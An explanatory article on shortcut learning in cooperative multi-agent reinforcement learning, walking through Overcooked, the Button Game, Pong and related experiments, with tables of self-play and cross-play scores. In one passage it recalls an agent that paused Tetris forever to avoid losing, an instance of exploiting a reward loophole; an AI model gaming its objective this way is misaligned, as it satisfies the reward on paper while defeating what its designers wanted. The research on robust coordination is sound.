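# Shortcut learning in multi-agent coordination, and whether partner-conditioned representations can avoid it

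## What is a shortcut in a cooperative task?

In a cooperative task, an agent learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature of the scene that happened to accompany the right move during practice, such as a dish lying on a certain counter, instead of responding to what its partners do. It earns a high reward with its practice partners and seems to respond to them. With a new partner, the feature no longer accompanies the right move, and the team stops working. This matters most for machines meant to work alongside people, since they will never have practised with almost all of the people they meet.

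One proposed remedy is a partner-conditioned representation, an internal encoding that varies with the partner's strategy and that the agent uses to choose its actions. "Strategy" here means what the partner is disposed to do over the coming steps, which the agent has to infer from the partner's behaviour.

### The task

Researchers usually model a cooperative task as a Markov game, in which several players act step by step on a shared state. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) uses a two-player version. At each time step $t$, the learning agent and its partner both see the joint state $s_t$, which covers the positions and objects of both players. The learning agent then picks an action $a_t$ and the partner picks $a_t^p$, each according to its policy, a rule that gives every action a probability in every state.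 The two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and both players receive the same reward $r(s_t, a_t, a_t^p)$. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) notes that when the reward is shared, neither player can tell from the reward alone whose action earned it.

The partner's policy $\pi^p$ is the unknown. At the start of each episode, meaning one run of the game, the training procedure draws $\pi^p$ at random from a partner population $\mathcal{D}_p$, and the learning agent gets no label to tell it which partner it has. Training then pushes the learning agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ towards the highest average return over that population:

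$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^p\sim\mathcal{D}_p}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t,a_t^p)\Big]$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The test uses partners from a separate population, $\mathcal{D}_p'$, which does not appear in the formula. So a policy can score highly on this measure for reasons that hold only in $\mathcal{D}_p$.

Much of the research uses a small game based on the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced it as a test of coordination in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a grid kitchen, and both can see all of it. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, dish it up and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Each cook has six actions: four moves, standing still, and "interact", whose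 effect depends on the tile the cook is facing. The five standard layouts each pose a different difficulty.

| Layout | What the two cooks have to sort out |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Staying out of each other's way in a tight shared space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does which job, since each cook's side of the kitchen favours different ones |
| Coordination Ring | Which way round to walk in a looped kitchen |
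| Forced Coordination | A joint routine across a barrier, since neither cook can serve a dish alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter to save the walk around it |

### What the current state leaves out

An agent that sees everything may still need to model its partner, as Coordination Ring shows. Suppose the partner has just picked up an onion and still faces the dispenser. The learning agent should move in whichever direction the partner is about to walk, clockwise or counter-clockwise, or the two cooks will meet head-on. The agent sees the same frame in both cases, so no function of that frame alone can give the right move in both.

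The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained without human data ran into exactly this. For any given part of the task they usually worked with one direction of travel and not the other. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. (These were informal observations, and the researchers presented them as such.)

The frozen picture leaves out recent history. Ahmad and colleagues argue that partners differ in timing, hesitation and rhythm of movement, which show up only over a sequence of steps. They are right, but players don't always need this history to coordinate. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that in a fully visible game, each player can work out every optimal joint plan from the current state and play its own part in one of them. The two then fail only if they pick plans that clash immediately. The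 head-on meeting in the ring is such a clash, but at many other moments in Overcooked, both players can take one harmless step, look again and re-plan.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives a rough measure of how often a single moment reveals a partner's habits, based on an agent that played Coordination Ring with human users. Of 5,000 observations, 2,349 (about 47%) matched one particular way of playing with a probability above 50%.

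Mutual information is the standard measure for this kind of thing. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ before seeing $Y$, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half the partners in the ring walk clockwise and half counterclockwise, the uncertainty about direction is one bit. The frozen picture doesn't reduce it, so the mutual information between picture and direction is zero. Seeing the partner's last few steps might remove the uncertainty entirely, in which case the mutual information between those steps and direction is one bit.

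### Familiar partners and strangers

The simplest way to get training partners is self-play, in which a policy trains with copies of itself or with agents that learn alongside it. Self-play produced famous results in competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success may not carry over to cooperative games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who plays worse than expected can only help the agent, whereas in a cooperative game a partner who does so hurts both players. In their small example, an agent heads for a joint payoff of 8, the human takes the other branch, and both end up with 1, the worst outcome in the game.

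A second problem is that many cooperative games have several equally good solutions, and self-play settles on one of them arbitrarily. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates this with the lever game, a very simple case in which two players who cannot talk each choose a lever and do well only if they choose the same one. Agents that train together soon agree on a lever, but a new partner has no way of knowing which one.

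Researchers use cross-play to expose the problem, pairing agents from separate training runs. The drop from the self-play score to the cross-play score is a quick indication of how well a policy will work with partners it did not train with. When Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately on Coordination Ring, the agents averaged 214 points in self-play and 96 in cross-play. A low cross-play score does not identify the cause of such a gap.

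Zero-shot coordination is the aim of doing well with a partner never met in training, without practising together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed an early method for it, a variant of self-play that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. Ad hoc teamwork is an older line of work with nearly the same aim. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define it as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which extends the idea to language models, Bowling and McCracken introduced it in 2005 and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. The two fields differ mainly in emphasis. Much of the research on ad hoc teamwork has focused on modelling the teammate,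 while zero-shot coordination began as a search for training algorithms that produce compatible agents across separate runs.

### Spurious features, shortcuts and conventions

A spurious feature is a feature of the joint state that predicts the right action with the training partners but not with others. A shortcut is a decision rule that earns high reward in training by relying on such a feature. Both definitions adapt ideas from image classification. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes spurious correlations as links between a label and some nonessential part of the input, links that tend to change when the data change. A change of partner is the relevant change in a cooperative task.

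Suppose that in the ring example, every clockwise partner in training leaves a spare dish on the top counter and no counter-clockwise partner does. The rule "if there is a dish on top, go clockwise" then earns as much reward as watching which way the partner walks, and it needs no memory. The rule fails when a new partner walks clockwise but leaves no dish. Mutual information does not protect against this, because its value depends on the population of partners. The dish carries the full bit of information about direction under the training population $\mathcal{D}_p$ but may carry none under $\mathcal{D}_p'$.

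A convention is an arbitrary agreement that emerges between agents trained together, such as which counter to pass objects over, whereas a shortcut is a single policy's reliance on a particular feature. The lever game has conventions but no shortcuts, because the scene contains no useful features and an agent better at interpreting it would do no better on the first pull. Shortcuts can also arise where no convention is needed. In the Button Game, a guessing game that Gessler and colleagues designed, one player can always work out the answer from what is in view, whatever the partner does, yet agents trained in self-play still fail with partners they did not train with.

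Conventions and shortcuts overlap when a policy treats the effects of a convention as facts about the task. Carroll and colleagues describe self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages that used only the top pot. When paired with a person who had decided to fill the bottom pot, such an agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. Using the top pot was a convention, and the policy took a shortcut by responding only to that pot, which worked as long as every partner kept to the convention. An agent can follow conventions without this weakness if it watches which pot its partner is filling and helps fill it.

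Making a policy rely on better cues helps if it has learned a shortcut, but if the problem is that it and its partner follow different conventions, this helps only when the partner's behaviour reveals its convention early enough for the policy to adapt.

### Where the term comes from

The term "shortcut" comes from work on image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for decision rules that score well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. In its toy example, a network must tell stars from moons, but in the training images the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify the shapes by position, so it does very well on new images arranged the same way and drops to guessing when the shapes move. The paper sorts decision rules into nested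 sets: rules that solve the training data, within those the rules that also solve new data from the same distribution, and within those the intended solution, which also works when the distribution changes. Shortcuts are in the second set but not the third, so a test drawn from the training distribution cannot detect them, however large it is.

Geirhos and colleagues also briefly discussed agents, but their lead example, a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, exploits a loophole in the reward. In a cooperative task, a policy can rely on the wrong feature even when the reward is exactly right.

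A closer precedent is causal confusion, from research on agents that learn by imitating an expert. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from recordings that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings but fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking, so the extra information makes the network drive worse. They cite similar results from driving experiments in the video game GTA V, where a policy that could see the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that could not, yet covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The problem is still open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known instance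 has needed either its own fix or burdensome live queries to the expert, and that no fix has been shown to carry over to another instance. It also notes that some earlier work denies that causal confusion is the problem and instead blames a shift between the situations seen in training and those met afterwards.

In both of these cases the misleading correlation was in the data from the start, but an agent that learns by acting can also create one itself. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a maze where a coloured signal at the entrance shows which of two goals is correct. Once an agent has settled on one path per colour, its location alone reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal. If a patch of ice then pushes it onto the other path, it goes to the wrong goal.

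The feature can also be another player. In the video game Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is a good guide to where the ball is. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents relied on the opponent's paddle to position their own and failed to catch the ball when the opponent was hidden. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, followed this up across 17 Atari games. They changed the games in ways meant to make them no harder for people, so that a lower score could not simply reflect a harder task. In Pong, for instance, they made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. Every type of agent they tested lost a significant part of its score. Pong is competitive and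 its players have no agreed conventions, but the policy's mistake is relevant to cooperation because it treats another player's habit as a property of the game.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) extends the vocabulary of shortcuts to agents that learn by reinforcement when to call a search engine and when to run code. A formatting cue that accompanied factual questions in training later triggers a web search on a mathematics problem. The paper measures reliance on a shortcut as the error on the group of cases with the highest error minus the average error. The measure is easy to apply to teams, with partners as the groups, and it shows poor performance with some partners that the average in $J(\pi_\theta)$ can conceal.

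Ahmad and colleagues introduced the term "shortcut learning" to cooperative skill learning in May 2026. They define a skill as a discrete code $Z$ that a high-level policy chooses and that fixes how a low-level policy acts for several steps. Earlier methods trained skills to be distinguishable by maximising $I(Z;S)$, the mutual information between the skill and the state. Ahmad and colleagues object that an agent can reach the maximum through small, repeatable variations in its own behaviour that have nothing to do with the partner, which they call shortcut learning. Their alternative, partner-aware skill discovery, rewards skills that remain recognisable across different partners. They cite a 2023 computer-vision paper for the term, rather than Geirhos and colleagues, and its meaning has changed slightly. The network that learned the corners was good at the task it trained on, whereas skills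 that differ only in trivial ways are easy to tell apart but may never deliver a soup.

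## How does training teach an agent the wrong feature?

An agent can learn the wrong feature when that feature always appears alongside the right one in episodes with its training partners. Acting on either feature earns the same reward, so the network tends to learn whichever is easier.

### Why reward cannot separate the features

In the ring kitchen, a dish lies on the top counter during training exactly when the partner walks clockwise. For any policy that acts on the partner's direction $c$, there is another that acts on the dish $f$ and takes the same action in every training state. The two policies have the same average return $J(\pi_\theta)$, and another million episodes with the same partners would not change that. Only an episode in which a clockwise partner leaves no dish, or a counter-clockwise partner leaves one, would favour the policy that acts on $c$.

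A partner with fixed habits never supplies that episode. A partner that is still learning changes its behaviour during training, but it changes to suit the agent. If the agent does better when there is a dish on the counter, the partner gets more reward for leaving one there, and the coincidence becomes more reliable with every update.

Suau and colleagues, whose maze agents could forget the coloured signal, formalised this problem for a single agent and named it policy confounding. They prove that predicting rewards and next states only in the states an agent's own policy visits never takes more variables than predicting them everywhere, and sometimes takes fewer. For example, an agent that always stands still needs no variables, because its reward is always the same. They trace several older findings to the same cause, including agents that relied on a timer, their own posture or the sequence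 of their previous actions. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, adds two more such findings from 2024.

The proof covers one agent, but the argument also applies to teams. Both policies determine which joint states occur, so either player's behavior can make a variable look unnecessary to the other. A new partner, like the ice in the maze, then pushes the team into states that the old behavior avoided.

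### The Button Game, with numbers

In the Button Game of Gessler and colleagues, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons, which lights one of $2N$ bulbs. Bob sees the bulb but not the animal, and guesses which animal Alice saw. Both players get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. With the buttons numbered from 0, pressing button $a$ lights bulb $2a$ for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog, so an even bulb means a cat whichever button Alice presses.

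Suppose there are 10 buttons and Alice has settled on button 3 in training. Bob then sees only bulbs 6 and 7. The rule "6 means cat, 7 means dog" earns him 10 points a round, and so does "even means cat, odd means dog".

Now give Bob a partner who picks buttons at random, and assume that he guesses at chance on any bulb he has not seen. One time in ten the new partner presses button 3 and Bob is right. The other nine times he gains 10 or loses 10 with equal probability, which averages out to zero:

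$$\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot 10+\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot 0=1$$

So Bob drops from 10 points a round to 1, and is right 55% of the time. A Bob who reads parity still scores 10, however many buttons there are. With $N$ buttons, the Bob who learned two bulbs scores $10/N$, so adding buttons lowers his score. If Alice had spread her choices over $k$ of the buttons in training, he would score $10k/N$, which is 5 points for five buttons out of ten.

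A real network usually gives a fixed answer for an unfamiliar bulb, rather than a random one. That answer depends on its starting weights and on what it has learned about other bulbs. For example, with a partner who always presses button 8, Bob could be right about both of her bulbs, one of them or neither, for an average of 10, 0 or −10. The chance assumption describes the average over many such pairings, and results for a single pairing can be much better or worse.

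Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns for itself how much reward to expect from each action. The pairs did well on their own. When the researchers swapped partners, the agents failed because they had overfitted to specific buttons. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons uniformly at random, and he got a perfect score in every pairing. They conclude that a lack of state coverage can fully explain what looks like a coordination problem. (Widening the range of states in training also raised cross-play scores in some Overcooked layouts.)

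That is right about the scores, but it doesn't establish what the second Bob learned. If he saw all the bulbs in training, he could have scored just as well by memorising which pet goes with each bulb as by learning parity. No partner in this game could reveal which he did, because every bulb a partner can light would be on his list. A two-player kitchen has far too many joint states to list, so there it matters a good deal whether the agent has memorised cases or learned a general rule.

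### Why the easier feature wins

The rule Bob learns from button 3 depends partly on how the bulb's number is encoded for his network. If the network has a separate input for each bulb, the inputs for the other 18 bulbs are never active in training, so training doesn't link bulb 8 to bulb 6. If the number is encoded in binary, bulb 6 is 00110 and bulb 7 is 00111. They differ only in the last digit, which gives the parity. With the binary encoding, a simple network trained on only those two bulbs would probably guess well on all twenty, without any change to the partner or the reward.

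Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, tested the effect of network design in a card game. Each card has a number and a letter, and both players can see both hands. The "hinter" knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a hint. Standard feed-forward networks trained in self-play won 85% of games with their own partner but only 27% with others, about the same as random play (28%). A second design takes in the features of a possible action alongside the features of the cards, so that it can compare them directly. Some agents with this design learned to match cards that were alike, and others learned to match cards that were as different as possible. When agents from separate training runs played together, they won 77% of games if both matched similar cards and 71% if both matched different ones,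 but almost none if they used opposite strategies.

Ten students then gave hints to the agents that had learned to match like with like. The agents guessed correctly 77% of the time, about as often as the students did with each other's hints (75%), even though the agents were trained without human data. This game requires a convention, so a poor cross-play score doesn't by itself indicate a shortcut. But the experiment shows that network design can determine which rules agents learn in self-play.

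The best account of why a network also learns the easier feature first is the proof in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a network by small corrections on batches of examples. The network in the proof classifies strings of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two values agree, a rule known as XOR. Neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the spurious feature, and it matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

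The ring kitchen has much the same structure. The network has to compare two moments to find the partner's direction, but a single frame shows the dish.

Training in the proof goes through two main stages. In the first, both features grow in proportion to their current size, but the spurious one also gets a steady push that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so it soon determines nearly every prediction. The second stage begins once those predictions are confident. Training weights each example by how far the network is from getting it right, so examples that the spurious feature already predicts correctly stop contributing much. Those examples make up most of the data, so most of the training signal for the true rule disappears. Accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the spurious feature holds and 0% on the exceptions, even with roughly as much training as the network would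 need to learn XOR without the spurious feature.

The full result requires the exceptions to be very rare. When they are more common, they pull the other way, because the network is confidently wrong about them and they carry a lot of weight. In simulations with enough exceptions, several neurons picked up the true rule around step 500. Other neurons kept the spurious feature, so the finished network contained both. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model with a single neuron, in which the true feature, while still small, grows at the rate

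$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This rate falls towards zero as the exceptions disappear.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as compression. They score a rule by adding the length of its description to the length needed to describe whatever it fails to predict, and the rule with the lowest total is preferred. On small data sets, that is a simple shortcut, because its description is short. A longer rule is preferred only when there is enough data for its better predictions to save more length than its description adds. They found that neural networks moved from feature to feature in the order this trade-off predicts.

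Suppose the true rule takes 90 more bits to write down than a shortcut that fails on a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. Recording where the shortcut fails takes $H(\lambda)=-\lambda\log_2\lambda-(1-\lambda)\log_2(1-\lambda)$ bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter total description after $90/H(\lambda)$ examples.

| Share of exceptions in training | Growth rate of the true feature, $R(\lambda)$ | Examples until the longer rule pays off |
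|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | about 190 |
| 1% | 0.091 | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | about 7,900 |
| None | 0 (in the limit) | never |

The bottom row describes an agent whose partners all share the same habit. More practice with them does not help, but practice with even a few partners who break the habit eventually would, at least by this arithmetic. However, both papers study classifiers that learn from labelled examples, whereas an agent in a kitchen learns from rewards and produces its own data. If it already relies on the dish, it may avoid the situations that would correct this.

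The same feature can also be easier to learn in one setting than in another. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, a newer training method that learns different features at a more even pace, on recognising handwritten digits in images that also contained a pixel correlated with the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the more dominant feature, and gradient descent did better because it concentrated on the digit. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel and Muon did better. Kasetty and colleagues also describe cases where the unreliable feature is the more complicated one, so having less data protects the learner from it.

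### Teammates that need no watching

When partners adapt, this process can lead agents to ignore their observations almost entirely. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Prediction Game, a multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) task. At every step, each of four agents picks an action and predicts what the others will pick. Their shared reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours, so it seems to need to model its teammates to do well.

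The researchers trained agents with memory (recurrent networks) and without it (feed-forward networks). They also trained "blind" versions of both, which received no observations, not even their own past actions. They then replaced two of the four agents in each trained team with programs that follow a fixed policy.

| Agent | Score when trained together | Score after two teammates are replaced |
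|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A blind agent can score about 9 because the agents themselves choose the actions they have to predict. If each agent settles into a simple pattern, the others can memorize it. The agents' recorded choices follow such patterns, with each agent sticking to particular actions. The agents that could see did much the same, and the mutual information between their observations and their actions was low. After the replacement, they scored no better on the whole than the blind ones. Repeating a fixed pattern is close to the policy of standing still in the analysis by Suau and colleagues, which needs no variables.

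Tessera and colleagues call these patterns conventions and describe them as a shortcut around modelling the partner. Strictly speaking, a blind agent's convention is not a shortcut, because the agent has no features to misread, but it has the same cause. The team earned a nearly perfect reward without any agent modelling its partner, so training gave the agents little incentive to learn to do so.

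The replacements were harder to predict than teammates with settled habits, so the drop in scores does not by itself show that a better agent would have avoided it. Each replacement is a program that repeats an action a set number of times, moves on to the next and eventually starts over. With four actions and three repeats, one program plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, starting at a random point in each episode.

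So in a third experiment, the researchers trained new agents from scratch with two such programs in the team. An agent without memory that has just seen a 2 cannot tell whether it was the first 2 or the last, so its best guess is another 2, which is right two times out of three, whereas an agent with memory can count the repeats. The recurrent agents did learn to predict these partners, the feed-forward ones did worse, and the blind ones failed. The mutual information between observations and actions was also much higher than before.

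The networks were therefore able to read a partner's behaviour all along, and they did so once the reward depended on it. Tessera and colleagues blame the design of the tasks more than the learning methods, and they report related weaknesses in several popular benchmarks. The third experiment also has a limit. Only the starting points changed between episodes, so an agent could still memorise the length of each partner's cycle. The experiment does not show how the recurrent agents would do with a partner that behaved in a different kind of way.

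### Following the paddle in Pong

The same thing happens in Pong, a competitive game, where agents learn to follow the paddle of a single opponent that never adapts. The opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the heights of the paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated.

Blüml and colleagues measured six trained agents in the original game and in their altered version, where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. (The score is points won minus points lost, in a game to 21.)

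| Agent | Original game | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. By contrast, when 128 people played 15 of the altered games, including Pong, their average scores fell in only two, neither of which was Pong. The sixth agent was IMPALA, whose score barely changed, and the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. Training on Pong therefore does not always produce this shortcut. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's result is probably due to how it gathers experience and updates its policy, but they leave the question for future work.

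*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that Pong agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use its paddle as an extra sign of the ball's position. The study compared this opponent with one that tracked the ball only as it approached and moved at random while the ball travelled towards the learning agent, which is when the agent needs to know where the ball is. Against this second opponent, an agent could not get above 15 points in 10,000 rounds of training.

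The paddle is much bigger on the screen than the ball, which may partly explain the problem. But Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that it also affects symbolic agents, which work with a list of objects and their positions and so can find the ball as easily as the paddle. They also warn against trusting pictures of what an agent "looks at". One such picture gave observers the impression that a PPO agent that played Pong perfectly understood where to return the ball, but when the opponent was hidden, the agent moved down and missed.

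Dillies and colleagues then encountered a version of this mistake in their own work, when they used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to recover the rules of Pong from the game's memory. For the opponent's paddle, the search returned the ball's vertical speed. The real rule, which compares the heights of the ball and the paddle, is more complicated, and the short formula fits the vast majority of moves. The search used no neural network, so a preference for simple rules is not unique to gradient descent. The researchers propose catching such errors through intervention, in this case by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the formula still predicts where the paddle goes.

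## When a new partner breaks the team, is a shortcut to blame?

A shortcut is one of four reasons an agent may do badly with a new partner. The agent may also lack skill, have met too few kinds of situations in training, or follow different conventions from its partner. All four can produce similar scores, but they need different remedies.

### What each cause predicts

Lack of skill is the easiest cause to check for, because an unskilled agent does badly with every partner, including copies of itself. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Yokai, a cooperative card game, using 22 versions of the same method. Before looking at cross-play, they discarded 11 versions whose self-play scores were too low. Without this step, the gap between self-play and cross-play can mislead. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi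 and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one kitchen, agents trained with a varied population of partners had no gap because they delivered almost nothing, averaging 1 point in both self-play and cross-play.

If the cause is poor state coverage, the agent fails in situations it did not encounter in training, whoever its partner is. It should therefore fail in the same way with its training partner when the two start from an unfamiliar arrangement of the kitchen.

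If clashing conventions cause the failure, the agent should do well with new partners that share its conventions and badly with the rest. Ma and colleagues' card-game agents showed this pattern, doing well only with agents that used the same matching rule.

If the agent relies on a shortcut, its success depends on the feature the shortcut uses. In the ring kitchen, an agent that follows the dish will do well with any new partner for whom the dish still predicts the direction. It will fail even with its own training partner if someone moves the dish.

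| Cause | Training partner, unfamiliar situation | New partner, familiar situation | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Fails | Fails | More or better training |
| Poor state coverage | Fails | Works | More varied situations |
| Clashing conventions | Works | Fails if the partner's habits differ | A shared convention, or adapting during play |
| Shortcut | Works if the feature still fits the partner's strategy | Fails if the feature no longer fits | Partners who break the link |

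These predictions assume a single cause, and a real agent can have several of these problems at once.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well. In their experiments, however, they count any episode with a very low reward as a failure, and they acknowledge that this criterion cannot distinguish between the two causes.

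Gross and colleagues look for failures by comparing how much reward each agent predicts. Agents that share a reward should predict about the same amount, so the method tests cases where their predictions differ widely, such as 100 and 20. In one task, 23% of the cases chosen by a search that used this comparison were failures, compared with 11% for the same search without it and 5% for random testing. The method would probably be less useful for diagnosing trouble with new partners, because Gross and colleagues tested only agents that had trained together. Two agents that had not trained together and had learned opposite conventions could both predict a high reward just before they collide.

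### Starting from other teams' kitchens

Gessler and colleagues tested the coverage explanation directly. For each of the five standard Overcooked layouts, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play with "state augmentation", which changes where episodes begin. At ten points during training, they had every pair in the augmented group play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then resumed training with copies of itself, starting every episode from a randomly chosen saved state. Different agents never trained together, so they could not learn a convention together. Both groups trained for the same number of steps.

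| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

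Two layouts had almost no gap even before state augmentation, probably because they offer few ways to score highly. In Forced Coordination, state augmentation nearly closed the gap. In the other two layouts, it made cross-play scores much higher, and no pair failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage explains most of the difficulty of coordinating with new partners in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

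The experiment supports this, with some qualifications. The gap of 71 points in the ring is still large. Part of the rise in cross-play there must come from skill, because the agents' self-play average also rose by 55 points and some found ways of playing worth about 300. The saved states also came from games between the same ten agents that later met in the cross-play test. This makes it a good test of whether coverage matters, but the scores may overstate how well the agents would do with outsiders.

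A small gap between agents doesn't guarantee success with people either. Gessler and colleagues also played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. Even in Cramped Room, these agents made no real progress once a person had left plates on several counters. They stood in corners or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again.

### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues then built new kitchens where they expected that coverage would not be enough. Each cook sees only two cells in each direction, and only one cook has access to a sign that shows which of two soups to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a cook that ignored its partner and alternated between the soups would average zero.

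The kitchens come in three kinds. In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the partner but deducts points. The Test-Time kitchens have no button, but the cooks get a signal when a delivery is correct, so they can work out a code as they play. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the signal, but the ingredient the informed cook puts in the pot reveals the recipe.

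The researchers tried self-play, state augmentation, Other-Play and fictitious co-play. Fictitious co-play trains one agent to play with frozen self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. The table also includes results that Chirra and colleagues published in November 2026 for programs written by the language model Claude Fable 5.1. Each cell lists the self-play score first, then the cross-play score.

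| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 | 231 / 218 |
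| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 | 212 / 203 |

In four of the six kitchens, self-play agents did worse with unfamiliar partners than if they had ignored them. Recordings of the games show that this happened because the agents had developed private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. A partner from another training run would stall or keep delivering the wrong soup.

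State augmentation made a big difference only in Demo Cook Simple, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. There, the ingredient in the pot means the same thing whoever puts it in, so a cook only needs to learn to interpret it. The meaning of an arbitrary signal depends on the partner, so a cook can see an onion on the middle counter thousands of times in training and still not know what a new partner means by it.

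This experiment did not test complete coverage, though. The agents in these kitchens have memory, and a saved state restores the scene but not the moves that led to it. An agent could have trained on every scene and still encounter unfamiliar sequences of moves.

The last column shows results for coding agents, which are language models that write a program for each cook, test it in self-play and revise it. They were told to write programs that would work with independently written partners. Their success means that the kitchens did not make the earlier failures unavoidable. When Chirra and colleagues instead told the models to maximise only the self-play score, the more capable models scored higher in self-play but also had larger gaps. More specialised conventions can explain why the gap grows as the players improve, but lack of skill cannot.

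### Why better coverage does not rule out shortcuts

Poor state coverage and shortcuts could both contribute to failures with new partners in the original kitchens. The success of state augmentation there doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the same training episodes can fix both problems.

Suppose an agent has only seen a dish on the top counter when its copy was walking clockwise. A state saved from another pair's game may have a dish there when the copy is about to walk counter-clockwise. Training on that state exposes the agent to an unfamiliar situation and also breaks the link between the dish and the direction. If the agent then does better with new partners, either change could be the reason.

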